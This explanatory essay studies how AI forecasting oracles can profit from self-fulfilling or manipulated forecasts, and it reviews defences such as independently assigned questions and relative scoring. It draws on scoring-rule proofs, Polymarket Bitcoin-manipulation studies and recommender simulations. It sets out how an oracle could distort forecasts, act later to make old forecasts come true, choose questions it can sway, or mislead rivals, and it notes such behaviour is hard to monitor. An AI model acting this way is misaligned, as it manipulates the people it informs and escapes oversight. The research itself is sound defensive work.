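Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the honest forecast is normally not the one that scores best. For any strictly proper scoring rule, they can construct a case with exactly one accurate forecast in which a different forecast scores better, even though the world dampens the effect of the published forecast. They also show that if the world's reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is also accurate is zero, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty. This fits the worked example, where honesty scored best only when the influence was zero or exactly 0.4.

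They also limit how large the mismatch can be. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, if the event's chance never changes by more than *b* points for each point of change in the forecast, the best-scoring report *p* satisfies

|*f*(*p*) − *p*| ≤ *b* × |*p* − 0.5|

The error can't be more than half of *b*, so an influence of 0.1 can make the best report wrong by at most 5 percentage points. With *b* = 0.3, the best report in the worked example is wrong by 3.75 points. This limit is reassuring for questions that an answer barely affects. It doesn't help much with the bank run, where a small change in the forecast can cause a larger change in the outcome.

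For questions with more outcomes, such as which of five ranges the national debt will fall in, Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations. They generated 1,000 random ways the world could react to a forecast and found the best report for 948; the other runs took too long. The reported probabilities were an average distance of 0.10 from the true ones, and the distance exceeded about 0.14 in a quarter of cases. The typical error was well below what the strength of the influence alone would allow. Unlike any real forecaster, the oracle in these simulations knew exactly how the world would react.

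For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some scoring rules keep the error as small as the designer likes, provided the influence has a known limit. However, they prove that every such rule must make the stakes vary enormously between probabilities. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near one half. A model trained with such a rule might become much worse at forecasting events with roughly even odds. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a certain level, and that level rises with the influence. Other proposals change what developers score, for example by asking for forecasts conditional on how people respond, or by scoring several forecasters against each other.

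All these results concern an oracle that takes account of *f*(*p*) when it chooses *p*. A model trained to fit recorded outcomes isn't rewarded for having changed them. Suppose developers repeatedly fit a model to the outcomes of many events like the one in the worked example, with *b* = 0.3. The model starts by publishing 30%, and the events happen 39% of the time. After developers fit it to those records, it publishes 39%, and the events happen 41.7% of the time. In the next round they happen 42.5% of the time, and the forecasts approach the fixed point of 42.9%.

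Oesterheld and colleagues think such a procedure could be safer, because it leads to honest forecasts without favouring whichever outcome is easiest to predict. It can still lead to bad outcomes. In the bank example, the process ends at 10% if it starts just below 60%, and at 90% if it starts just above. An arbitrary starting point may therefore cause a bank run that the oracle did not select.

Machine learning researchers often aim for the best-scoring forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider it typically more desirable than a fixed point because it has the lowest error once the model is in use. That makes sense for a navigation system, but the newspaper's oracle would get its lowest error by announcing that a bank run was certain. They add that the best-scoring forecast is usually much harder to find, because the developer must explore how the world would react to every possible model.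 Retraining usually finds a fixed point quickly. Manipulation is therefore less likely to emerge from simple retraining, but this is less reassuring for a model that already understands how people react to forecasts.

### Ways to influence an outcome during the delay

In the worked example, *b* covers everything the answer can change before the question resolves. For the debt question, this includes decisions other people make over ten years.

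The most obvious way a forecast can change the outcome is through the people who read it. Lenders can react to an 80% forecast within days, and a government has time to rewrite its budget several times before 2036. Boeken and colleagues cite a 2021 Covid forecasting project that deliberately kept its horizons short because new public health measures were unlikely to affect the numbers much in that time. Betting markets offer some evidence on whether influence grows with longer horizons.

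People will probably also ask the same question more than once. If a finance ministry asks about the debt every month, the oracle will give about 120 answers before the first one is scored. Each answer gives readers another chance to react, so even small influences could add up.

An oracle's answer to one question can also affect the outcome of another. A forecast of low economic growth may discourage investment, which would reduce national income and make the debt larger relative to it. An oracle that is not myopic per question therefore has a reason to distort its growth forecast to make its debt forecast more accurate. Influence may also pass between different companies' oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine two AI companies that each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle's forecast accounts for the fact that people will see the other's answer. The two could produce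 a self-fulfilling forecast even if each ignored the effect of its own answer.

The oracle could also affect how the outcome is measured. The Brier score uses the outcome that the training system records, so changing the record earns the same reward as changing the debt. Over ten years, a statistics office may revise how it calculates national income, and someone may have to decide whether the debts of state-owned companies count. An oracle could gain by influencing either decision, for example through its answers to officials who ask how best to measure the economy. For scoring, *f*(*p*) is the chance that the question resolves yes, whether or not the resolution matches what happened.

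Tampering may be easier if an AI system resolves questions by reading the news. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested how a single fake article affects AI forecasters. Among forecasts that originally disagreed with the article, adding it reversed 82% of stock forecasts and 74% of prediction-market forecasts. Rerunning the stock forecasts without the article reversed only 17%. The systems tested were making forecasts rather than resolving questions, and a system that resolves questions from official figures should be harder to fool. An oracle that only answers questions can't plant a fake article. But journalists may report its predictions, and a careless resolver might treat a report of a confident forecast as evidence that the event had happened.

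### Foresight and hindsight

Rubi and Johannes call it foresight when an oracle aims to be accurate at the time it answers, and hindsight when it aims for its answer to turn out accurate when the question resolves.

Under the Brier score, an oracle with a hindsight policy can have a strong reason to keep influencing the outcome. Once it has published *p*, its reward if the event happens, minus its reward if it doesn't, is

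2*p* − 1

After a forecast of 80%, the oracle's reward is 0.6 higher if the event happens. After a forecast of 50%, its reward is the same either way. In the worked example with *b* = 0.3, choosing the best-scoring report over the honest one gained about 0.001. A system that can bring about the event it has predicted may gain hundreds of times as much. An honest 80% forecast creates the same incentive to influence the event as a dishonest one.

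An oracle that can only answer questions has few ways to act on that stake. But developers often use the same model for forecasting and other work, such as writing code, sending messages or managing money. Suppose a model forecast in 2026 that the debt would exceed a year's national income, and in 2031 it helps a finance ministry plan its spending. With a hindsight policy, it has an incentive to recommend plans that increase the debt, but with a foresight policy it doesn't, because nothing it does in 2031 can improve the answer it gave in 2026. A hindsight policy is also harder to monitor. People can examine a published forecast for signs of manipulation, but to catch a system acting on an old forecast, they would have to watch everything it does until the question resolves.

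On old questions, a model that reports its honest estimate earns the same score as one that chooses its report to maximise its score, so training on those questions rewards both equally. Rubi and Johannes see some reason to think such training would produce the honest model. The score-maximising model also has to estimate the probabilities, and then has to work out which report would score highest, an extra step that gains nothing on old questions.

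The difference would appear on a question with two fixed points, say 80% and 30%. A model that maximises its expected score would answer 80% rather than 30%, because its average reward is −0.16 instead of −0.21. A model that only reports honest estimates could give either answer, and something other than the expected score would determine which. The argument that training favours the simpler model is weaker with live training, because the score-maximising model's extra calculation can then raise its score.

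### Experiments with language models

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly tested whether language models choose self-fulfilling forecasts. A simple test would be to describe the bank and its depositors to a model, tell it how its forecast will be scored, and see whether it announces a run.

Experiments on related questions give only indirect evidence. In *Reflexivity as Prompt*, Park (2026) told three models about the investor George Soros's theory that market prices affect the businesses they are supposed to reflect. The models then forecast whether the US stock market would rise or fall in the next month, using anonymised data from the dot-com bubble and the 2008 financial crisis. The full theory raised GPT-5's accuracy from 52.8% to 59.0% when the model had 60 months of price history, but lowered it from 54.9% to 50.7% when it had 36 months. Gemini 3 Pro improved in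 both cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no consistent benefit. Each figure comes from only 144 forecasts, so a change of six points could easily be due to chance. The data were historical, so the models could not have influenced the outcomes. The experiment tests whether a model can use a theory about feedback in markets, a skill it would need to exploit its own influence.

Hudson ran a closer test in a toy environment where predictors could gain by influencing someone's choice of action. Training predictors to compete against each other kept them from learning to manipulate the choice and removed manipulation that models had already learned. Only taking away the incentive removed less of the learned manipulation, and did so more slowly. If language models behave the same way, a developer who trains an oracle on questions whose outcomes it can influence may not be able to remove the manipulation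 it learns just by switching to questions it can't influence.

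## Does more time give more influence? Evidence from betting markets

Prediction markets pay people for being right about events that some of them can change. On Polymarket, a bettor can buy a contract that pays $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 80 cents works as a forecast of 80%. Someone who holds that contract gains if the event happens, and so does an oracle that has already forecast 80%. Bettors' behaviour can show how strong the incentive is for people who understand it, but not whether training would teach a model to respond the same way.

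Most people who bet on an election or a war can't do much to influence it, but people who bet on the price of Bitcoin can move that price by trading Bitcoin if they have enough money.

### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at or above its price at the start. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) treats the launch as a natural experiment. If bettors were pushing the price to win their bets, Bitcoin trading should jump just before each window closes, and only after the launch.

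They found this on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Net order flow (the gap between buying and selling) in the last ten seconds jumped by about 50% compared with the months before Polymarket offered such contracts. The jump was about 3.9 times larger in the 6% of windows where the odds were still close to even. In those windows, about a quarter of the final price move reversed within ten seconds. A price move should last if real news caused it, but there is no reason to expect that if traders were pushing the price to win a bet.

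Manipulating Bitcoin's price to win these bets may be worthwhile, even though the bets are small compared with trading in Bitcoin itself. In a typical window, people traded about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. But Bitcoin's price typically moves by only 0.066% in five minutes, and a manipulator only has to push it past the starting price in the last few seconds.

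Dai and colleagues compared the order flow in the last ten seconds of each window with the typical flow earlier in the same window to find the windows most likely to contain a push. They classed the top tenth, about 1,600 windows, as manipulated. This measure uses neither the betting odds nor the outcome. Weekends accounted for 44% of the manipulated windows, compared with 27% of the normal ones. Trading is thinner on weekends, so the same amount of money moves the price further.

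Some of these pushes overturned bets that looked almost settled. When bettors gave one side at least a 90% chance with ten seconds left, that side lost 1% of the time in normal windows and 34% of the time in manipulated windows where the push went against it. A contract on the other side cost at most ten cents, so winning a third of the time would return, on average, more than three times the stake, before subtracting the cost of the push.

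The 34% doesn't prove intent, since heavy selling of Bitcoin makes "up" less likely to win whatever the sellers' motive. The timing of the launch, the concentration in close windows and the quick reversals are better evidence that people were pushing the price on purpose.

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could see which accounts, or wallets, made money. They labelled a wallet a manipulator if it took part in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Of roughly 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. Over two months, these wallets made $8.2 million in manipulated windows, where ordinary bettors lost $7.6 million, and roughly broke even in the rest. Because the rule selects wallets by profit, some of the 821 may just have been lucky, and lucky bettors would also tend to break even elsewhere, so the $8.2 million is a rough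 estimate of what manipulators gained.

The evidence doesn't fit well with an innocent explanation, that dealers were buying Bitcoin to offset their risk. A dealer who has sold many "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and might buy Bitcoin to offset that loss. But in the windows where pushes overturned a third of the results, one side was almost certain to win, so small changes in Bitcoin's price barely affected the contract's value and dealers had almost nothing to offset. Dealers' exposure also built up steadily during a window, while net Bitcoin buying was still close to zero after 215 of the 300 seconds and a large burst came in the last ten.

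### Longer windows and averaged prices

Polymarket had offered a fifteen-minute version since October 2025, which settled by the same rule and attracted heavy betting. Order flow in the last ten seconds before settlement rose by only about 7%, and Dai and colleagues detected no effect on the price and no reversal afterwards. This suggests that longer contracts are not always easier to manipulate, as they would be if more time always gave more influence.

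They explain this with a model in which a manipulator gets one push, just before the close. Before that, *n* other orders arrive, each a purchase or a sale. A fraction π of them come from traders who know what Bitcoin is really worth, and the rest are random. The push can decide the result only if the earlier purchases and sales nearly cancel out. For an even number of orders, the chance that they cancel exactly is

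C(*n*, *n*/2) × ((1 − π²)/4)^(*n*/2)

where C(*n*, *n*/2) is the number of ways to arrange equal numbers of purchases and sales. If π is 0.3, this chance is about 46% after two orders, 15% after ten and 1% after fifty. The manipulator can still push after fifty orders, but other people's trades have almost always settled the matter by then.

The model doesn't fully explain the result. It implies that close finishes are rarer in longer contracts, and that a manipulator should be just as willing to influence the outcome when one occurs. But Dai and colleagues found at most a modest rise in trading even in fifteen-minute windows with close finishes. Their main test covered the four months before the five-minute contract launched, so perhaps few bettors had learned to manipulate outcomes by then.

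A later rule change gives cleaner evidence, because the contract otherwise stayed the same. Polymarket used to settle the five-minute bet on prices at single instants. From 14 August 2026, it used averages over 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds could move the final figure only a sixth as much. In the eleven weeks before the switch, sides with at least a 90% chance of winning lost 27% of the time when someone pushed the price against them, compared with 0.7% in normal windows. After the switch, they lost 2.5% of the time when pushed against, compared with 2.0% in normal windows. Publicity may also have deterred some manipulators, because Bloomberg had reported the study's first version in July.

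Profits fell too. Using the same rule as before, Dai and colleagues identified 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows before the switch. Those wallets made $8,000 in such windows over an equally long period afterwards. Wallets that had merely been lucky before the switch would also have made less afterwards, so the fall in overturned bets is more convincing evidence than the fall in profits. There was little sign that manipulators had adapted by spreading their pushes over the whole minute.

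### One push or many

The Bitcoin result doesn't carry over directly to an oracle's forecast, because the extra time in the fifteen-minute contract comes before the push, whereas with a forecast it comes after the answer. But a simple calculation shows when time after a push weakens it and when time helps it.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a question resolves yes if some quantity ends above its starting level. Each month adds a random, normally distributed change with standard deviation σ, so without interference the chance of yes is 50%. Someone who wants a yes adds a push of size δ in the first month. After *T* months, the random changes have a combined standard deviation of σ√*T*, and the chance of yes is

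Φ(δ / (σ√*T*))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the person repeats the push every month, the total push is δ*T* and the chance becomes Φ(δ√*T* / σ). The table uses a push one fifth as large as σ.

| Type of push | Chance of yes after 1 month | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One push that lasts | 57.9% | 52.3% | 50.7% |
| The same push every month | 57.9% | 75.6% | 98.6% |
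| One push that grows 5% a month, as do all the random changes | 57.9% | 52.9% | 52.4% |
| One push that grows 5% a month, while the random changes don't grow | 57.9% | 53.9% | almost 100% |

A single push loses most of its influence on the outcome as other events accumulate, even though the shift it causes is permanent. Repeated pushes in the same direction gain influence over time because they add up faster than random changes, which partly cancel out.

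If the effect of an early push compounds, its relative influence grows in the long run only if it compounds faster than everything else that affects the outcome. For example, if a forecast about the national debt raises interest rates in 2027, the government has to borrow more and then pay interest on the extra borrowing. But the cost of a recession in 2027 would grow in the same way. This kind of compounding slows the dilution of an early push but doesn't give it an advantage over other early events.

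### How long a published number affects people

The Bitcoin manipulators could trade the asset they were betting on. An oracle can influence events only through people who read its forecasts, so a closer comparison is the effect of a market price on people who see it.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, measured how long a distorted price lasts. For each of 817 markets on Manifold, a site where winnings could go to charity, they randomly chose whether to raise the price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 or leave it alone. Other traders undid part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the difference between the groups was still visible after 60 days. Prices were harder to manipulate in markets with more traders, or when another site offered odds on the same question.

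A push can last partly because traders learn from the price itself. Someone who sees 55% instead of 50% may conclude that other people know something. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulated election market. A bettor with a large budget and a biased view could shift the price for a while, and the shift was larger and lasted longer when other bettors followed the crowd or were slow to learn.

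These results suggest that a widely read forecast could affect other forecasts for months, especially on obscure questions with no independent estimate. Neither study measured whether the distorted prices changed the events. Smart and colleagues mention that voters might react to election odds as they sometimes do to polls, but consider the question unresolved.

### Tampering with the measurement

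A bettor can also interfere with the record that decides the bet rather than with the event itself. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes a trader who bet $119 that Paris would pass the equivalent of 64°F on 15 April and made a $21,398 profit. A sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport had recorded a sudden rise in temperature that no other nearby station picked up. The French weather service complained to the police about possible tampering, and Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport. When NPR published the story, investigators had not established what happened.

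A cheat can rig a bet on a day's highest temperature with one brief spike, which wouldn't be enough to rig a bet on an averaged price. The spike can come at any hour, so a longer measuring period gives the cheat more chances. The effect of time depends partly on whether a question resolves on an average, a maximum or the value at a single moment.

The other case involved a journalist whose reporting could decide a bet. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (2026), Fabian, the military correspondent of the Times of Israel, describes how bettors threatened his life to make him rewrite a report of an Iranian missile strike. According to the Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), one message arrived five days after the report and gave him 90 minutes to change it. The bettors still had time to pressure the person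 who recorded the strike after the missile had landed.

### Which kind of push an oracle's answer resembles

A single answer about 2036, published once in 2026, most resembles the first row of the table. It may alarm lenders for a few weeks, but ten years of elections, recessions and budgets follow. The influence *b* of such an answer could well be smaller at ten years than at one, even though the reward covers a longer period.

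An oracle that people consult every month is closer to the second row, provided its answers lean in the same direction and each one influences readers further. The oracle wouldn't have to plan this, because the same model produces all the answers. If the developers score them all on the 2036 outcome, training could reinforce a shared lean for its combined effect. But readers may react strongly to the first warning and ignore the next fifty, and then the repeated answers would have little more influence than a single one.

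Readers' reactions can also change direction over time. If an 80% forecast first raises borrowing costs and later leads the government to cut spending, its influence at ten years could be the opposite of its influence at one month.

Even with a long delay, the oracle could influence the outcome near the end. If people are still asking it about the debt in late 2036, and the debt is very close to a year's national income, a small reaction to its answer could decide the question. The oracle would be in a similar position to a bettor with ten seconds left. Resolving the question on an average over several years would weaken this late influence, but would do little against an early answer that permanently changed government policy.

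To decide between these cases, researchers would need to know how long readers' reactions last, whether repeated answers keep influencing them, and how strongly other people push back. They could adapt Rasooly and Rozzi's design by publishing a random half of an oracle's forecasts, keeping the rest secret, and comparing the outcomes at different delays. If publication changed the chance of an event from 50% to 52%, the experiment would need about 5,000 questions in each half for the difference to equal two standard errors, and testing a ten-year delay would take ten years.

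## Why an oracle may prefer questions it can sway

The Polymarket bettors who pushed Bitcoin's price could choose which time windows to bet on. Similarly, an oracle with any say over which questions it answers can gain by favoring those whose outcomes it can change.

Under the Brier score, the oracle's best average reward is −0.25 for a fifty-fifty event it can't affect, −0.10 for the worked example with an influence of 0.6, and about −0.01 for an event that is already 99% certain. An oracle that wanted the highest reward per question would therefore choose the near-certain question first, then the one it can sway, and skip the fifty-fifty one.

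### Paying for improvement on the crowd

An oracle is of little use on questions that are already 99% certain, so a common approach is to reward a forecaster only for improving on another forecast, such as a crowd's. The reward is then how much better the oracle's Brier score is than the crowd's.

Scoring the oracle against the crowd works well if the oracle can't affect the event. When the true chance is *q* and the crowd's forecast is *c*, an honest forecast gains (*q* − *c*)² on average. On a near-certain question, the oracle and the crowd both say 99%, so the oracle gains nothing.

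Now suppose that the crowd said 30% about the event with an influence of 0.6, before the oracle published anything. The oracle publishes 100% and the event's chance rises to 90%. The crowd's forecast then earns an average of

0.9 × (−0.49) + 0.1 × (−0.09) = −0.45

The oracle earns −0.10, so its gain over the crowd is 0.35. The crowd's forecast may have been right before the oracle answered, but the oracle's answer made it wrong.

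| Question | Crowd forecast | Best average Brier reward | Best average gain over the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already 99% certain | 99% | −0.01 | 0 |
| Fifty-fifty, no influence | 50% | −0.25 | 0 |
| Fifty-fifty, no influence | 30% | −0.25 | 0.04 |
| Influence of 0.3 | 30% | −0.24 | 0.02 |
| Influence of 0.6 | 30% | −0.10 | 0.35 |

To gain 0.35 on a question it couldn't affect, the oracle would have to know that the crowd was wrong by 59 percentage points. Real forecasters gain far less. *ForecastBench* (2024) describes an ongoing test of AI forecasters that draws half its questions from prediction markets and other forecasting sites. Dominus (2026) explains in *The Copier Line* that the test's main leaderboard now subtracts the market price's squared error on those questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. The median forecast of a group of superforecasters,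 people chosen for their strong records, beat the market by about 0.017, and the best AI system beat it by 0.022. By swaying one question in the table, the oracle would gain about twenty times the superforecasters' margin.

The repair, which subtracts the crowd's score, also changes which report is best whenever the oracle can affect that score. With an influence of 0.3, the best report under the plain Brier score was 37.5%, below the accurate forecast of 42.9%. Under the crowd-relative reward it is 52.5%, because the oracle now gains by moving the event's probability away from the crowd's 30%.

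Even an honest oracle scores better on questions it can sway. With an influence of 0.6, the accurate forecast of 75% still gains 0.20 over the crowd. So an oracle could come to prefer such questions without giving an inaccurate answer.

Whether training teaches this preference depends on what it rewards. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends that developers report which of a model's actions receive credit. If a developer assigns every question and credits only the forecast, the model gets no reward for choosing questions well. Turtel and colleagues' procedure also removes the advantage of getting an easy question, because it compares four answers to the same question. The preference becomes a worry in live training when the model can influence which questions it gets or choose which events to forecast.

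### Choosing which claim to make

Some questions leave part of that choice to the oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider asking for the most likely value of a quantity and its probability. Under the plain Brier score, the oracle could score almost perfectly by naming a nearly impossible value and correctly giving it a probability near zero. They instead use a reward that rises with the probability of the claim. One version adds 1 point to the Brier score if the claim comes true, so a claim with probability *o*, honestly reported, earns *o*² on average.

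This reward is meant for an oracle that is paid only when nobody reads its answer. If people do read it, the reward can favor an answer that changes the outcome. Suppose investors ask which start-up is most likely to double its sales this year. Company A has a 30% chance whether or not the oracle names it. Company B has a 10% chance, but the publicity from being named would raise that to 60%. Naming A earns 0.09 and naming B earns 0.36, so the oracle names B, and its forecast of 60% is accurate.

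Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the worst questions to ask, when people will see the answer, are those where the oracle can make an unlikely option likely just by giving it. The oracle is then "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". Good questions are ones whose outcomes don't depend on anyone knowing the answer, or ones that are "top answer preserving". To define this, they give the oracle a list *L* of allowed answers, including a blank answer ∅. If *R*(*o*′) is the reward for answer *o*′, a question is top answer preserving when

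arg max E(*R*(*o*′) | *o* = ∅) = arg max E(*R*(*o*′))

with both sides taken over the answers in *L*. The left side is the answer that would match events best if the oracle said nothing. The right side is the answer that scores best once people have seen it. In the start-up example the left side is A and the right side is B, so the question fails. If naming A raised its chance to 40% and naming B raised its chance only to 25%, the question would pass, even though either answer would change events.

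For a probability forecast, the result also depends on how finely the oracle can answer. Suppose an event has a 30% chance if the oracle stays silent, and the oracle may answer only in multiples of 10%. With an influence of 0.05, the best answer is 30% whether or not people can see it. With an influence of 0.3, the best answer becomes 40% once people can see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke wrote the condition for a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which picks from a short list of safe answers, so coarse answers fit that design.

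The condition is hard to check in practice because it requires knowing how events would unfold after each possible answer, and nobody knows that for a question about 2036.

### Skipping questions

An oracle that may decline to answer can choose its questions by staying silent. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) proved in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that several common scoring systems already give human forecasters an incentive to choose questions this way. Take a forecaster whose average Brier penalty is 0.16 on a site that ranks people by their average. An honest forecast of 20% or 80% has an expected penalty of 0.16, and any forecast in between has a higher one. To protect her average, she should skip every question with a true chance between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that chance exactly. If her forecast is between 40% and 60%, answering will worsen her average whatever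 the outcome.

Scoring forecasters relative to the crowd doesn't fix this if the site still averages the scores. When the crowd gives 5% to something a forecaster knows is impossible, she gains only 0.0025 by saying 0%. If she usually gains more than that, correcting the crowd lowers her average.

Adding up the relative scores removes that reason to skip questions, but it rewards copying. Because the Brier penalty is convex, the average of several forecasts scores at least as well as those forecasts do on average. Someone who knows nothing about a question can therefore expect to score above the typical forecaster by repeating the crowd's average.

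Long questions create another kind of selection, because some of them can resolve early in only one direction. A question about whether a leader will leave office by 2036 can resolve yes at any time, but can resolve no only at the end. Sempere and Lawsen found that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site, rewarded overstating the probability of yes on such questions. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and if it doesn't happen then, the question resolves no after a year. A forecaster gets the best expected score by saying 74% for those two weeks. If the event happens, the two weeks make up her entire score on the question, and if it doesn't, they count for only two weeks out of 52. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, Metaculus avoids this problem by counting a score of zero for the time between an early resolution and the planned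 closing date.

A developer could make the same mistake in training an oracle. Suppose it asks a thousand ten-year questions about leaders leaving office, and after two years updates the model on those that have resolved. All the questions resolved by then will have resolved yes. The model would learn to exaggerate the chance of early change, and the other questions would correct this only after ten years, when the model might no longer be in training. Sempere and Lawsen quote a human forecaster who reasoned similarly about an antitrust question. A yes would earn him a lot of points, while a no would probably take five years, by which time "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

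### Wanting more questions, or fewer

Rubi and Johannes describe two goals that an oracle might have if it optimises for more than the current question. The two would look the same in training. An oracle that maximises its total accuracy prefers a rapid stream of questions, ideally easy ones. An oracle that minimises its total inaccuracy prefers that people stop asking, or that they ask easy questions if they continue.

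The Brier reward is never above zero, so an extra question can lower an oracle's total reward but never raise it. If the developer adds 0.25 to every reward, a fifty-fifty question becomes worth 0, the question with an influence of 0.6 becomes worth 0.15, and a 99% certain question becomes worth 0.24. The constant doesn't change which forecast is best for a given question, but it gives an oracle that adds up its rewards an incentive to seek more questions.

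An oracle can lose little by distorting an answer to get better questions later. It loses only 0.01 by giving a report that is 10 percentage points from the truth. If the distortion replaces a single later fifty-fifty question with one like the example with an influence of 0.6, the oracle gains 0.15.

An oracle could affect which questions it is asked later in fairly ordinary ways. An alarming debt forecast will probably prompt more questions about debt. A model that ends its answers with suggested follow-up questions could choose topics where readers follow its forecasts closely. Developers also use language models to write forecasting questions in bulk, and a model that wrote its own could favour questions about outcomes it expected to influence.

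Hiding answers during training doesn't necessarily prevent this. Rubi and Johannes note that an oracle might predict a hypothetical world in which nobody sees its answer, and still distort the prediction to get better questions in the real world. An oracle that cared only about the current question would have no motive to do this. They think developers can hope for this myopia by default when an answer doesn't affect which questions follow or how they turn out, but live training doesn't meet that condition.

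### Experiments on changing future inputs

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning systems change their own future inputs to make their task easier. A news recommender, for example, might score better if its least predictable readers left, but a training method that optimizes only the present recommendation may never teach it to drive them away. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when it exists but training doesn't lead the system to act on it, and they built small tests to see which training methods reveal such incentives.

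In one test, a forecaster predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the forecaster predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. The forecaster can therefore make its next question easier by accepting a worse score now.

Ordinary training almost never produced this distortion. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners in large populations often distorted their predictions, and more frequent replacement also made this more common.

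Their other test is the game Carlsmith describes, in which an agent can give up points to help its successor. Q-learning failed it in three of five runs. An agent tends to repeat its last action, so one that gives up points has usually just benefited from having done so the time before, and Q-learning wrongly credits that benefit to the present action. The same error could reinforce an oracle's tendency to lean the same way each time it answers a question about the debt.

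Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Showing readers a story increased their interest in its topic and affected how likely they were to come back. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but changed the readership and its interests faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of reader was left. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, so weaker systems may have been unable to find the incentive. The simulation shows that a change of training method can bring out this behaviour, but it doesn't show how often real recommenders do it, because the researchers built the influence in.

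A remedy called context swapping moves the learners between separate copies of the environment, so a learner that makes the next question easier leaves before it can benefit. This reduced the behaviour to near its normal level in both small tests. However, with ten learners and replacement at every step, agents still gave up reward as much as 20% of the time. Context swapping also didn't work well in the news simulation.

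Later work by Hudson lists population-based training and economic competition as selection pressures that could lead forecasters to exploit their influence, even if no single training update rewards it. Krueger and colleagues' tests compare training methods, so they are harder to apply to a finished language model. Someone would first have to explain the goal to the model or train it in the game.

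### Taking the choice away

The simplest defence is to have an independent process assign the questions. *ForecastBench* requires every model to forecast every question in a set of 1,000. If a model skips a question, the organisers fill in the crowd's forecast for market questions and 50% for questions generated from datasets. A 50% forecast always receives a penalty of 0.25. An honest forecaster who knows the true chance does at least that well on average, so it gains nothing by skipping these dataset questions. Sempere and Lawsen suggest a similar remedy for human contests.

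With an oracle, the people who write the questions would also have to work without seeing its earlier answers. But a finance ministry that receives an alarming debt forecast will want to ask why. A developer could let the oracle answer such follow-ups but train it only on the list of questions written independently of its answers. This would stop the oracle from gaining from the follow-ups it prompts, though it could still influence the events on the list.

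Another defence is to compare scores only among answers to the same question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the question's average score from each score and divides by the spread. Metaculus' "Peer score" is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, so the scores on each question add up to zero. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the version that *ForecastBench* uses for dataset questions. The organisers estimate each question's difficulty from how all the methods did and subtract it from the Brier penalty.

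An easy question is easy for everyone, so these comparisons remove most of the reward for choosing one. They remove the reward for influence only if the other forecasters can take the oracle's answer into account. Suppose the oracle's published forecast of 100% raises the event's chance to 90%. A rival who sees the forecast can say 90% and get an expected score of −0.09, slightly better than the oracle's −0.10. A crowd that said 30% beforehand and didn't update has an expected score of −0.45. A developer who wants to remove the gain from influence therefore has to collect the comparison forecasts after the oracle's answer is public, or from forecasters who can anticipate it.

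Relative scores also have a drawback, because they reward a forecaster when its rivals do badly. Sempere and Lawsen describe someone who opens fake accounts and makes bad forecasts with them to look better by comparison. They also point out that forecasters lose by sharing what they know. An oracle scored this way would have a reason to give other forecasters misleading explanations.

The third option is to screen out questions the oracle can influence. With a crowd forecast of 30%, an influence of 0.1 lets the oracle gain at most about 0.001 over the crowd. An influence of 0.3 lets it gain 0.02, slightly more than the superforecasters' margin over the market. With a limit of around 0.1, the oracle would therefore gain much more from forecasting skill than from influence, at least in this example.

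Screening out questions whose outcomes a forecast could influence requires someone to estimate that influence before asking, which is difficult when readers have ten years to react. It would also exclude many of the most useful questions, since people often want a forecast because they can do something about the outcome.

### Advice questions

In 2026, one developer trained a forecasting model on questions that had already been resolved, including personal decision questions such as "If I do X, will I regret it?" People often ask language models for advice, and rewarding a model based on how a decision turned out might produce better advice than rewarding it for pleasing the user.

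If a developer trained an oracle live on questions about whether someone will regret a decision, the oracle's influence on the outcome could be very strong. The person asks in order to decide, and may be the only one who reads the forecast. She usually has no crowd forecast to compare it with. She also reports later whether she regrets the decision, and the forecast may affect how she judges it.

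The oracle can also affect whether its forecast gets a score, because nobody finds out whether she would have regretted X unless she does it. Suppose she is choosing between two jobs and will take the one with the better chance of satisfying her. The first has a 50% chance and the second 25%. If the oracle reports both honestly, she takes the first job and the oracle's average Brier reward is −0.25. If it gives the first job only 20%, she takes the second, and its honest forecast of 25% earns −0.19 on average. The false forecast is never scored because she doesn't take the first job. Hudson gives a version of this example with the log score and no jobs, taken from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm.

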